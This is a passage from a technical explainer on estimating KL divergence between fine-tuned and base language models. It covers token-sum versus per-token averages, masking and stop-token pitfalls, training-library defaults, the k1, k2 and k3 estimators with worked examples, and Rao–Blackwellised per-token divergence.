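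Only the sum over tokens is the sequence-level KL. A developer who knows the average length can recover it from the pooled mean, since 0.029 nats per token × 100 tokens = 2.9 nats. Averaging the per-output means instead gives tokens in short answers more weight than tokens in long ones, so multiplying the result by the average length gives the wrong total, here 10.5 nats, more than three times the true figure.

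Dividing each output's sum by its own length also breaks the step in the proof that averages over the next token with the prefix fixed, because the length depends on tokens that come later. In the earlier example, if first token A leads to an output of 100 tokens and B to one of 2 tokens, with no other difference between the models, the sequence-level KL is 0.37 nats. Averaging the per-output means gives 0.022 with exact next-token divergences, but −0.075 with the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. The negative value is due to bias, so more samples will not remove it.

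This kind of average is common in practice. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) write KL(πθ‖πref) in their training objective, where πref is the reference model. They estimate it by taking the per-token mean for each answer and then averaging over answers. They also trained models of several sizes for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Helpfulness dropped in all of them at around 0.3 nats per token, and they use that value as their main KL budget. Their theory, however, limits the divergence between distributions over whole answers. If every answer had 200 tokens and came from the fine-tuned model, 0.3 nats per token would mean 60 nats per answer, the nominal KL divergence of a filter that passes about one output in 10^26.

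With a fixed dataset, the prefixes come from the dataset's text, so the summed divergence depends on which text it contains. In the two-token example, the sum is 0.37 nats if every text begins with A and 1.01 nats if every text begins with B, even though the models are the same. A fixed dataset lets a developer compare many models on exactly the same text, but the result is not KL(πθ‖π0) unless the text is a fresh sample from πθ.

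### Length and the comparison with a filter

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens and 0.5 nats over 50. Two models can therefore change places when the measure changes:

| Model | Nats per token | Tokens per output | Nats per output | Filter with the same nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | Passes 1 in 148 |
| Short answers | 0.04 | 50 | 2 | Passes 1 in 7.4 |

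The model with short answers has four times the divergence per token, but the output distribution of the model with long answers has moved further from the base. The two measures can also disagree within a single training run. If answers grow from 100 to 400 tokens while the pooled mean per token falls from 0.03 to 0.015 nats, the model appears to be returning towards the base, although the sequence-level KL has doubled from 3 to 6 nats.

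For a comparison with a filter's nominal cost, the right quantity is the sum. The chain rule applies to the filtered policy as well, and it shows why length drops out. Let w(s) be the probability that the base policy, continuing from prefix s, ends with a passing output. Before the first token this is the acceptance rate w, and for a finished output that passes it is 1. By Bayes' rule, the filtered policy gives the next token v the probability

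πF(v | s) = π0(v | s) × w(sv) / w(s),

where sv is the prefix with v added. The log-ratio of that token is ln w(sv) − ln w(s). Along a passing output these differences cancel except at the two ends, which leaves ln 1 − ln w = ln(1/w).

Suppose that a grader passes 1 proof in 16, and that a good choice of method in the first sentence raises the chance of passing to 1/2. That sentence accounts for ln 8 = 2.08 nats, and the rest of the proof accounts for the other 0.69. A closing remark that has no effect on the verdict adds tokens but no divergence. The filter's total divergence is 2.77 nats whatever the output length, which is 0.055 nats per token for outputs of 50 tokens and 0.0055 for outputs of 500. A per-token mean from the fine-tuned model therefore has no fixed relation to ln(1/w). A developer who measures 0.03 nats per token needs the output lengths to tell whether the model's total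 divergence is above or below the filter's nominal 2.77 nats.

Sequence-level KL is the right measure for comparing a fine-tuned model with a filter. For example, Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, and the tuned model's sequence-level KL from the starting model was 6.76 nats, averaged over prompts. On a single prompt, a filter with that KL would pass about 1 output in 860.

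### Stop tokens and outputs cut short

The sum should include the stop token, because it is sampled from the policy like any other token. Suppose the base policy stops with probability 0.01 at every position, the fine-tuned policy stops with probability 0.02, and the two have the same distribution over tokens when they don't stop. Their outputs then average 100 and 50 tokens, counting the stop token. The divergence is 0.0039 nats at each position, or 0.20 nats over the 50 positions of an average fine-tuned output.

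If a script sums the log-ratios but leaves out the stop token, the result is badly wrong. At each ordinary token the model did not stop, which is slightly less likely under the fine-tuned policy, so each one contributes ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102. An average output has 49 ordinary tokens, so the script returns −0.50 nats. The stop token would have added ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

Generation software also cuts off any output that reaches a maximum length. With a cap of N tokens, the chain-rule sum ends at position N and gives the exact divergence between the two policies' capped outputs. This is a lower bound on the divergence without the cap, because every D that the cap removes is zero or positive. Amini and colleagues first define their estimators with a cap and then let N grow. A filter's nominal divergence and the fine-tuned model's divergence are comparable only if both use the same cap, since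 a grader that rejects unfinished answers selects for brevity as well as quality.

When an output was cut off, attaching a stop token that the model never produced introduces an error into the log-ratio. For example, if the fine-tuned policy gave stopping a probability of one in a million at that point and the base policy gave it one in ten thousand, the false token adds −4.6 nats.

The other is to discard every cut output. Suppose that the fine-tuned policy finishes 50% of its outputs within the cap, that the base policy finishes 90%, and that the two policies assign the same relative probabilities within the finished outputs and within the unfinished ones. The divergence under the cap is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats. If a developer keeps only the finished outputs, they are no longer a sample from πθ, and each has a log-ratio of ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59.

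### Masks

Software processes outputs in batches, as a rectangular table with one row per output, and fills the ends of the shorter rows with padding. A mask of ones and zeros marks the tokens to count. Several mistakes in the mask change the result without causing any error message:

- Padding in the denominator. If answers of 50 tokens sit in rows of 500 and the script divides by all 500 positions, the per-token mean comes out at a tenth of its true value.
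- Padding that shares a token with the stop signal. A mask that removes every occurrence of that token also removes the genuine stop.
- Prompt tokens in the sum. The user wrote them, so their log-ratios measure how the two models predict the user's text, and can have either sign.
- A shift by one position. The model's distribution for a token comes from the position before it, and a misaligned mask drops the first token of the answer or includes the last token of the prompt.

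When a model calls a tool such as a search engine, the results become part of its context. If both models use the same search engine, it has the same probability of returning a given result to the same query, so these probabilities cancel in the log-ratio. An exact calculation therefore leaves the tool's tokens out of the sum but keeps them in the prefix for everything the model writes afterwards. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a reinforcement-learning trainer in the company's TRL library, describes excluding tool tokens from the output lengths that the trainer logs.

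A good test for these mistakes is to take a few outputs from two different models, compute each output's total log-probability separately under both, and check that the difference matches the masked sum of log-ratios. Checking that a model's divergence from itself is zero catches none of them, because every log-ratio is then zero whatever the mask includes.

### What training libraries compute by default

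TRL implements Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that draws several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest. By default, it uses no KL penalty and logs no KL value. If the developer turns the penalty on, the loss that Hugging Face documents divides by the total number of tokens in the group of answers, so the penalty is a pooled mean per token. The original GRPO loss averaged within each answer first. A variant called Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, preferably the maximum length, which keeps the penalty proportional to the sum over tokens. Hugging Face defines the logged "kl" only as an average over the generated answers, without specifying whether it is per token or per answer. Swift, another training library, has a nearly identical definition.

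The source code of verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, offers four ways to combine token values into a loss. Applied to the two kinds of answer above, with 20 and 180 tokens, they give:

| Setting in verl | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| token-mean | Pooled mean over all tokens | 0.029 |
| seq-mean-token-sum | Sum within each output, then mean over outputs | 2.9 |
| seq-mean-token-mean | Mean within each output, then mean over outputs | 0.105 |
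| seq-mean-token-sum-norm | As seq-mean-token-sum, divided by a constant (here 500) | 0.0058 |

The function that does this has no default mode, but an older, deprecated loss function defaults to the pooled mean. In the modes that average over outputs, verl leaves out any output whose tokens are all masked. If a developer masks every token of each cut-off answer, the average therefore covers only finished answers and has the bias described above.

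The same file contains a function that subtracts a multiple of the log-ratio from each token's reward. Over a whole answer, these deductions add up to a multiple of the sequence log-ratio, which is the sum over tokens. The file also computes "ppo_kl", a per-token mean of log-ratios between the policy before an update and the policy being updated. This value can stay close to zero at every update while the model moves far from the base policy over the whole run.

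Because library defaults differ, a developer who wants to compare a run to a filter should save the token log-ratios and their mask. Summing the log-ratios within each output, then averaging over the outputs for each prompt, estimates the sequence-level KL regardless of what the library logs.

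## The log-ratio estimator and its two lower-variance alternatives

The simplest estimate of the sequence-level KL is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over a sample of the fine-tuned model's outputs. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post, compares this estimate with two alternatives that vary much less when the two policies are close. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes the last of the three estimators as popular among practitioners. All three need only the probabilities that the two models give to the sampled text, so software does not have to store whole next-token distributions.

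### Definitions

For an output y drawn from the fine-tuned policy, let r = π0(y)/πθ(y). The three estimators average the following quantities over the samples:

- k1 = −ln r, the log-ratio ln(πθ/π0)
- k2 = ½(ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The values for a single sample show how they differ:

| r | Meaning | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 100 times as likely after fine-tuning | 4.61 | 10.60 | 3.62 |
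| 1/2 | Twice as likely | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 1 | Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Half as likely | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 100 | A hundredth as likely | −4.61 | 10.60 | 94.39 |

Near r = 1, k2 and k3 are both close to ½(r − 1)². They differ farther from 1, and for large r, k3 grows in proportion to r.

The base policy's probability belongs in the numerator of r. If a script inverts the ratio but still samples from the fine-tuned policy, k3 estimates a different quantity. For the exact 1-in-16 filter, the inverted ratio gives 16 − 1 − 2.77 = 12.2 nats.

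### The log-ratio estimator, k1

The expected value of k1 under πθ is KL(πθ‖π0) by definition, so k1 is unbiased however far apart the two policies are, as long as the divergence is finite.

As with the coin in the first section, an estimate from a small sample can still be negative, because k1 is negative for every output that is more likely under the base policy. Schulman says k1 is negative for half of the samples, but this is roughly true only when the policies are very close. In his two tests below, k1 is negative for 48% and 31% of the samples.

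Large negative values are rare, however. The fine-tuned policy gives each output with a log-ratio of −c or lower at most e^(−c) times its base probability. The base probabilities of these outputs add up to at most 1, so the chance of drawing one of them is at most e^(−c). The same argument applies to M independent outputs taken together, so the probability that their average log-ratio is −c or lower is at most e^(−Mc).

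This gives a simple test for mistakes. Suppose 100 outputs have an average log-ratio of −0.1 nats. If the samples and probabilities are right, the chance of an average this low is at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, whatever the two policies are, so a developer who sees it should look for an error. The script in the previous section that left out the stop token returned −0.50 nats on average, so 100 outputs would be enough to reveal the mistake. An average of −0.01 nats over 100 outputs does not show a mistake, because the bound is then e^(−1), or 37%.

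*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that replacing negative estimates with zero makes the estimator biased. The negative samples have to stay in because they cancel the excess of the positive ones. In Schulman's first test, where the true divergence is 0.005 nats, setting every negative log-ratio to zero would raise the average to 0.042 nats, more than eight times the true value.

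### Why k2 works for close policies

Squaring the log-ratio makes positive and negative values both count as evidence of a difference. The resulting estimator, k2, is biased, but the bias is small when the policies are close. Schulman explains why using f-divergences, which have the form E[f(r)], where f is convex, f(1) = 0, and the average is over the sampling policy. KL divergence has f(r) = −ln r, and k2 has f(r) = ½(ln r)².

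Write r = 1 + δ, where δ is small for every output. The average of δ is zero, because the average of r is

Σ πθ(y) × π0(y)/πθ(y) = Σ π0(y) = 1.

A Taylor expansion of f around 1 therefore loses its first-order term, and what remains is

E[f(r)] ≈ ½ f″(1) E[δ²].

Both functions have a second derivative of 1 at r = 1, so both averages start with ½E[δ²] and differ only from the third order on. In Schulman's version, which treats the policies as nearby members of one parametrised family, this shared second-order term is a quadratic form in the parameter change. Strictly, k2 does not fit the usual definition of an f-divergence, because ½(ln r)² is convex only up to r = e, but the expansion doesn't need convexity.

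For distant policies, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, give an exact expression:

E[k2] = ½ × (variance of the log-ratio) + ½ × KL².

The second term is negligible when the true KL is 0.01 nats but dominates when it is several nats. At a true KL of 6 nats, k2 averages at least 18 nats.

### How a control variate gives k3

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that a statistician adds to an estimator to cancel some of its noise. The quantity r − 1 is suitable because its average is zero. Adding any multiple of it to k1 leaves the average unchanged:

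E[−ln r + λ(r − 1)] = KL(πθ‖π0) for every weight λ.

The added term cancels noise because it moves against k1. If a sample has a large r, its log-ratio is low and r − 1 is high. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance of the two is exactly −[KL(πθ‖π0) + KL(π0‖πθ)], so it is never positive. The weight with the lowest variance is then

λ* = [KL(πθ‖π0) + KL(π0‖πθ)] / Var(r).

This formula contains the divergence that the developer is trying to estimate, so Schulman set λ = 1 instead. Since ln r is never greater than r − 1, this choice makes every sample's estimate zero or positive. The resulting estimator, k3, is the vertical distance between ln r and its tangent line at r = 1.

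But a non-negative estimator can still have high variance. Amini and colleagues point out that λ = 1 does not guarantee a variance as low as k1's. If the best weight is far below 1, the added term introduces more noise than it removes.

### Schulman's tests on bell curves

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, using ten million samples. Shifting one distribution by 0.1 gives a true KL of 0.005 nats, and shifting it by 1 gives 0.5 nats. The first two rows below are his results. The last row comes from the formulas for normal distributions, at the divergence of the 1-in-16 filter. All figures are multiples of the true KL, and the spread is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate.

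| True KL, nats | k1 spread | k2 bias | k2 spread | k3 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 2.77 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

When the KL divergence is 0.005 nats, k2 and k3 are far better than k1. A relative standard error of 10% takes 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3, and the bias of k2 is only 0.2%. At 0.5 nats, the bias of k2 is 25% and k3 is only slightly more precise than k1. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2 because it was unbiased and had lower variance.

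For normal distributions like those in Schulman's tests, k3 has lower variance than k1 only up to a divergence of about 0.63 nats, just above the largest he tested. At 2.77 nats, k3 needs about 45 times as many samples as k1 for the same precision. This is because the best weight λ* falls from 0.995 in his first test to 0.58 in his second and 0.02 at 2.77 nats. For normal distributions, λ* is also the share of k1's variance that the best weight can remove, so at 2.77 nats even the best choice would remove only about 2%.

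Tang and Munos ran a similar comparison on small discrete distributions, where they could calculate the true divergence. They measured the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, over 100 simulations. With few samples, k2 and k3 both had a lower error than k1. With many samples, k2's error stopped falling because only its bias was left. The number of samples k1 needs to have a lower error than k2 depends heavily on the divergence. In Schulman's bell-curve tests, it would be about 16 at 0.5 nats and more than 60 million at 0.005 nats.

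### The exact filter

Bell curves overlap everywhere, whereas a filtered policy never produces some of the outputs that the base policy produces. Take the 1-in-16 filter from the earlier sections and suppose that the fine-tuned model matches it perfectly. Every sample is a passing answer with r = w = 1/16, so each estimator returns the same number for every sample:

| Estimator | Calculation | Result, nats |
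|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln 16 | 2.77 |
| k2 | ½ × (ln 16)² | 3.84 |
| k3 | 1/16 − 1 + ln 16 | 1.84 |

For a filtered policy, only k1 is correct. The log-ratio has no variance, so by the formula of Yao and colleagues, the expected value of k2 is half the squared divergence. This is too high for strict filters and too low for mild ones. It is correct only when the filter passes 13.5% of outputs, where the divergence is 2 nats.

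The error in k3 has another cause. Its proof needs the average of r to be 1, but here that average is 1/16. The sum in the proof runs over the outputs that the fine-tuned policy can produce, and these have only 1/16 of the base policy's probability. In general, the average of k3 is

E[k3] = KL(πθ‖π0) − (base probability of the outputs that πθ never produces).

Here the missing probability is 15/16, and 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, allowing for rounding. Amini and colleagues state in a footnote that, for k3 to be unbiased, any output with probability zero under the sampling policy must also have probability zero under the reference. A finite KL(πθ‖π0) requires the reverse condition, so it does not imply that k3 is unbiased.

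The mistake is hard to notice. Every sample gives the same value, so the observed standard error is zero and drawing more samples doesn't change the estimate. The result also looks plausible, because the best-of-n formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, equals k3 evaluated at r = 1/n, and gives 1.84 nats for n = 16. A developer who kept 1 in 16 samples and measured k3 could easily conclude that the model had the divergence of best-of-16.

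k2 and k3 have this problem even when the divergence is small. A filter that passes 99% of outputs has a divergence of 0.01005 nats, but k2 and k3 both return about 0.00005, which is 200 times too low. The argument for close policies requires r to be near 1 for every output, including those that only the base policy produces.

### A model that almost matches the filter

A real network gives every output a nonzero probability, so the support condition formally holds, but the problem now appears as high variance. The model from the first section gives a rejected answer 0.01% of the time and otherwise keeps the base policy's proportions. A passing answer still has r of about 1/16, but a rejected answer has r = (15/16)/0.0001 = 9,375.

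The average of k3 is now correct. Passing answers contribute 1.83 nats and rejected answers contribute 0.0001 × 9,365 = 0.94 nats, for a total of 2.77. But a third of that total comes from rejected answers, which occur once in 10,000 draws. A sample of 1,000 contains no rejected answer about 90% of the time, and k3 then returns 1.84 nats with an observed standard error of zero, just as it does for the exact filter. With one rejected answer in the sample, k3 returns 11.2 nats, so no sample of 1,000 gives an estimate near the true value.

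A single rejected answer barely changes the log-ratio estimate, k1. Its log-ratio is −9.15, so one among 1,000 samples lowers the estimate from 2.77 to 2.76. The standard deviation of a single sample is 0.12 nats for k1 and about 94 for k3. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 nats therefore takes two samples with k1 and nearly 900,000 with k3.

The contrast grows as the model gets closer to the filter:

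| Probability of rejected answers | True KL | k1 spread | k3 spread | Chance that 1,000 draws miss them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.18 | 1.47 | 1.32 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 2.69 | 0.73 | 8.6 | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 2.77 | 0.12 | 94 | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 2.77 | 0.02 | 940 | 99.9% |

The two estimators respond differently because one uses the logarithm of r and the other uses r itself. The bound for k1 above implies that r exceeds t with probability at most 1/t. A tail that shrinks this slowly can give r a very large or infinite variance. Taking the logarithm makes the tail fall off exponentially, so the negative log-ratios add at most 2 to the mean square of k1.

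Comparing k1 and k3 on the same samples shows whether the tail is missing. The k3 estimate minus the k1 estimate equals the sample average of r, minus 1. If the sample represents the tail well, this average is close to 1 and the two estimates agree. If the sample misses the tail, the average is close to 0 and k3 is almost 1 nat below k1. k3 can never be more than 1 nat below k1, but a single sample with a very large r can push it far above.

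### The film-review experiment

Amini and colleagues found the same behaviour in a real language model. Their base policy was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. To make it write positive reviews, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. They generated four continuations for each of 5,000 training examples, formed all six pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive continuation in each pair.

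They took 512 held-out reviews, used the first two to eight tokens of each as a prompt, and drew 4,000 continuations per prompt from the tuned model. They then computed each estimate from M samples per prompt and repeated this 4,000/M times to see how much it varied.

| Estimator | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on the whole-sequence ratio | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
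| Control variate with fitted weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |

The figures are in nats, and the number after each ± sign is the standard deviation over the repetitions. The figures appear to be averages over all 512 prompts. If so, the log-ratio of a single output has a standard deviation of about 0.16 × √512 = 3.6 nats, and one sample for each of several hundred prompts gives a good estimate with k1. With k3, the same precision would take about 250 samples per prompt.

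The estimate from k3 is also 0.48 nats too low. Since k3 minus k1 equals the average of r − 1, the average ratio over two million samples must have been 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this bias to numerical instability in computing r − 1, but samples that missed the tail of large ratios would produce the same shortfall. Their results don't show which explanation is right, though other details of the experiment fit the missing tail. The samples with extreme ratios were often negative reviews, which the base model wrote readily and the tuned model almost never did. The instability was worst for prompts with a neutral or negative opening, and for some prompts the variance of the ratio appeared to be unbounded.

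Fitting the weight removed the instability. For each prompt, Amini and colleagues estimated λ* from 1,000 samples and used it in place of 1. The result was unbiased but, to two decimal places, no more precise than k1, as the bell curves would suggest. At 6.76 nats their best weight is about 0.00002, so the control-variate estimator is practically the same as k1 and reduces the variance by only about that fraction.

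Fitting the weight can fail when the tail is rare. In the example with a leak of 0.0001, the best weight is 0.0013, which would remove all the variance because the log-ratio takes only two values. But a pilot sample of 1,000 usually contains no rejected answers, so r does not vary and the developer cannot estimate the weight from it.

The experiment did not include k2. The formula above implies that k2 would have averaged at least ½ × 6.76² = 22.8 nats, more than three times the true value.

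### Summing k3 over tokens

The experiment tested k3 on the ratio of whole outputs, but training software usually applies it to each token and adds the results. Let r_t be the base policy's probability for the token at position t, given the prefix, divided by the fine-tuned policy's. The estimate for one output is

Σ_t (r_t − 1 − ln r_t).

For a fixed prefix, r_t averages to 1 over the next token, as long as the fine-tuned policy can produce every token the base policy can. Each term is then an unbiased estimate of the next-token KL, and by the chain rule the sum is an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level KL.

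The two versions of k3 contain the same log-ratios but treat the ratios differently. The whole-sequence ratio is the product of all the r_t, so moderate deviations multiply into huge ones. The token version adds them. For a simple comparison, let every token be a coin toss that is fair under the base policy and lands heads 60% of the time under the fine-tuned policy. The divergence is 0.020 nats per token, and r_t is always either 0.83 or 1.25. The spread for a single output is:

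| Estimator | 100 tokens (2.01 nats) | 400 tokens (8.05 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.99 | 3.97 |
| k3 on the whole-sequence ratio | 7.4 | about 3,500 |
| k3 summed over tokens | 0.055 | 0.11 |

Each next-token distribution has changed only a little, so k3 does well on each one, and the sum keeps that advantage at any length. Real outputs would show a smaller gain, because the divergence differs from prefix to prefix, which makes the sum vary.

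The gain disappears if the fine-tuning has changed a few tokens drastically. Suppose an answer passes the 1-in-16 filter only if it makes the right choice at each of four tokens, and the base policy gets each one right half the time. The exact filtered policy has r_t = 1/2 at those four positions, so the token version of k3 returns 4 × 0.193 = 0.77 nats instead of the true 2.77. The error is 2 nats, half a nat from each position, which is more than twice the error of the whole-sequence version. It can exceed 1 nat because that limit applies to each token separately, not to the sum.

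If the model instead makes each wrong choice with probability 0.0001, the estimate is unbiased but has a spread of about 100 nats per output. About two-thirds of the time, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains no wrong choice, and the estimate is again 0.77 nats. Filters for a correct final answer or a particular format could well concentrate their effect in this way.

A developer can check the token-level k3 estimate against k1 on the same outputs. If k3 is lower than k1 by much more than k1's standard error, the sample has probably missed some rare tokens with large ratios.

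### Which estimators developers use

When KL enters the reward, the usual estimator is k1, the difference in log-probability. Yao and colleagues cite InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, as an example. The sample code in *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, Lambert's lecture on regularisation, also computes k1, by summing the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under each model and subtracting one total from the other.

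Per-token k3 became common through DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO. Shah and colleagues study only the per-token forms of k1 and k3 because these are the most common in practice. The function *k3_kl_token_estimate* in PyTorch's TorchRL library returns a k3 value for each token and leaves masking and summing to the developer. According to its documentation, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the policy in the denominator of r.

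Whole-sequence estimates are harder to avoid for diffusion language models, which have no simple next-token probabilities because they fill in masked tokens in several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced the log-probability of a whole output with a computable lower bound. They rejected k3 because it contains the exponential of a difference that grows with output length. When they trained a model on Sudoku puzzles with each estimator as the penalty, the reward stagnated with k3, collapsed midway with k1 and rose steadily with k2.

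That result is about training and is weak evidence about measurement. A training penalty acts through its gradient, and k2 can have the right gradient even though its value is biased. *MDPO* (2025), which also trains diffusion models, reports only small differences between k2 and k3 in preliminary experiments and uses k2 because it is simpler to compute. It avoids k1 because negative values might accidentally reward the model. That concern is reasonable for a training penalty, but it is not a reason to avoid k1 when averaging over a finished model's outputs.

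### Choosing an estimator

k1 summed over the whole output is the safest of the three estimators for comparing a fine-tuned model with a filter. It remains unbiased when the model no longer produces most of the base policy's outputs, and it becomes more precise as the model approaches the filter. When the divergence is very small, the noise can be many times the true value, so a developer should keep the negative values and use enough independent samples to make the standard error small compared with the divergence.

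Per-token k3 is the better choice when the model has changed slightly at many positions, as often happens after a few training steps. Its estimate should match k1's on the same samples to within sampling error. Whole-sequence k3 is suitable only when the policies are close (a KL below roughly half a nat, if the bell-curve results carry over) and the sample average of r is near 1, so it is unsuitable for strictly filtered policies.

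The squared estimator k2 is useful for roughly monitoring small changes, such as the difference between a policy before and after one update, when a bias of a few per cent doesn't matter. It is unsuitable for reporting a divergence of several nats. If the software can access the full next-token distributions, a Rao–Blackwellised estimator can compute each token's divergence exactly, which largely removes the need to choose between k1 and k3.

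## Computing each token's divergence exactly along sampled text

The estimators k1 and k3 use only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. A developer who can see both models' full next-token distributions can remove the noise from sampling the next token by replacing its log-ratio with the expected value given the prefix. This is an example of Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known.

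### The procedure

Amini and colleagues applied the technique to the divergence between language models, and reported finding no earlier use of it in the literature or in open-source training libraries. For one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Draw an output y from the fine-tuned policy.
2. Run both models over the prompt and the output, and take each model's full next-token distribution at every position.
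3. At each position, compute the next-token divergence D(y<t) from the chain rule exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary.
4. Add these divergences, up to and including the position where the model stopped.
5. Repeat for M outputs and average the sums.

The sampled tokens now matter only because they form the prefixes of later positions.

In the two-token example from the chain rule, the fine-tuned policy picks A as the first token with probability 0.9. The log-ratio of that token is +0.588 for A and −1.609 for B. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator uses the average of these two values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 0.368 nats whichever token was sampled. At the second token, it adds 0 nats after A and 0.637 nats after B.

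| Output | Probability under πθ | k1 | Sum of exact divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 0.45 | 0.588 | 0.368 |
| A, tails | 0.45 | 0.588 | 0.368 |
| B, heads | 0.099 | −0.926 | 1.005 |
| B, tails | 0.001 | −5.521 | 1.005 |

Both estimators average 0.43 nats, but the standard deviation for a single output is 0.49 with k1 and 0.19 with the exact sums. k1 therefore needs between six and seven times as many outputs for the same precision. The remaining variation in the exact sums comes entirely from whether the text began with A or B.

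### Bias and sign

The estimator averages the exact next-token divergences over prefixes sampled from πθ, so it is unbiased by the chain rule. It can never be negative, since every term is a KL divergence.

Unlike k3, the estimator needs no support condition beyond a finite KL(πθ‖π0). The 1-in-16 filter depends on four fifty-fifty choices, and the exact divergence at each is ln 2, so a single output gives the correct total of 2.77 nats. Summing k3 over tokens gave 0.77 nats. If the model still makes each wrong choice with probability 0.0001, a single output again gives 2.77 nats to two decimals.

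### Variance, and a theorem that does not hold

At a single position, averaging the log-ratio over the next token never increases the variance. The variance of the sampled log-ratio is the variance of D(y<t) across prefixes plus the average variance of the log-ratio after a given prefix, and the exact calculation removes the second term.

Amini and colleagues also claimed that the variance of the whole sum never exceeds that of k1, but this is false in general. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), who include two of the three original authors, give a counterexample in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. The original proof introduces an independent copy of the text for each position and later merges the copies into one. Merging them ignores the correlations between positions, which affect the variance of a sum.

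To see what can go wrong, let S be the sum of exact divergences along an output and let N be k1 − S, the noise from the sampled tokens. N averages zero, and

Var(k1) = Var(S) + Var(N) + 2 Cov(S, N).

Using S alone removes the last two terms, which lowers the variance unless the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than half the variance of N. The covariance is negative when tokens with high log-ratios lead to prefixes after which little divergence remains, so the noise in k1 cancels part of the variation in S.

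A pass/fail filter produces this pattern. The same two-token base policy gives each of its four outputs probability 1/4. If a grader rejects only "B, tails", the acceptance rate is 3/4, and k1 is ln(4/3) = 0.288 nats for every passing output, so its standard deviation is zero. The filtered policy picks A two-thirds of the time, so the first token's divergence is 0.057 nats. The second token's divergence is zero after A and 0.693 nats after B, where the filtered policy always picks heads. The sum is 0.057 nats for two-thirds of the outputs and 0.750 nats for the rest. It averages 0.288 nats, which is correct, but its standard deviation is 0.33 nats.

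With a stricter filter the contrast can be larger. Suppose 1 answer in 32 opens with a method that always succeeds, and the other openings lead to a passing answer 1 time in 31. The overall acceptance rate is again 1/16. The exact per-token divergences then sum to 1.06 nats for half the filtered answers and 4.49 for the other half, while k1 is 2.77 for all of them. For a model that nearly matches the filtered distribution, k1 may therefore be more precise than the sum of exact divergences.

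A developer does not have to choose blindly, because a run that computes S has everything needed for k1. Re and colleagues combine the two as

k1 − α(k1 − S),

which is k1 at α = 0 and the Rao–Blackwellised estimator at α = 1. It is unbiased for any fixed α. The best weight is Cov(k1, N)/Var(N), and with it the variance is never above that of either estimator. For the filter that rejects "B, tails", the best weight is 0. In the original two-token example it is 0.72, which brings the standard deviation down from 0.19 to 0.04 nats. In practice the weight has to come from data, and fitting it on the same outputs that it then corrects can introduce a bias. Re and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting: they split the outputs into groups, correct each group with a weight fitted on the others, and average the results.

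### Results on language models

In the GPT-2 film-review experiment, Amini and colleagues measured the same 6.76 nats with the Rao–Blackwellised estimator as with k1, with a smaller spread:

| Samples per prompt | Spread of k1, nats | Spread of the Rao–Blackwellised estimator, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At one sample per prompt, the variance fell by about half, so k1 needs roughly twice as many samples for the same precision. If these figures are averages over all 512 prompts, the standard deviation for a single output fell from about 3.6 to 2.5 nats. The remaining 2.5 nats come from differences between the texts, because some reviews contain many positions where the two models disagree and others contain few. Only more samples can average out this variation.

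Re and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight pairs of models from three families. The table gives the variance of the Rao–Blackwellised estimator divided by that of k1, for outputs of up to 256 tokens:

| Models compared | Variance ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 tuned on film reviews | 0.86 |
| Tülu-3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2, consecutive rounds of preference training | 0.06 to 0.11 |

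The gain was largest for pairs that were close together, and the same held across prompts. For consecutive training rounds, one output was as informative as 9 to 17 outputs with k1. For GPT-2, the gain was much smaller than the halving that Amini and colleagues reported on a similar task, so developers should not expect a fixed saving even for one kind of model.

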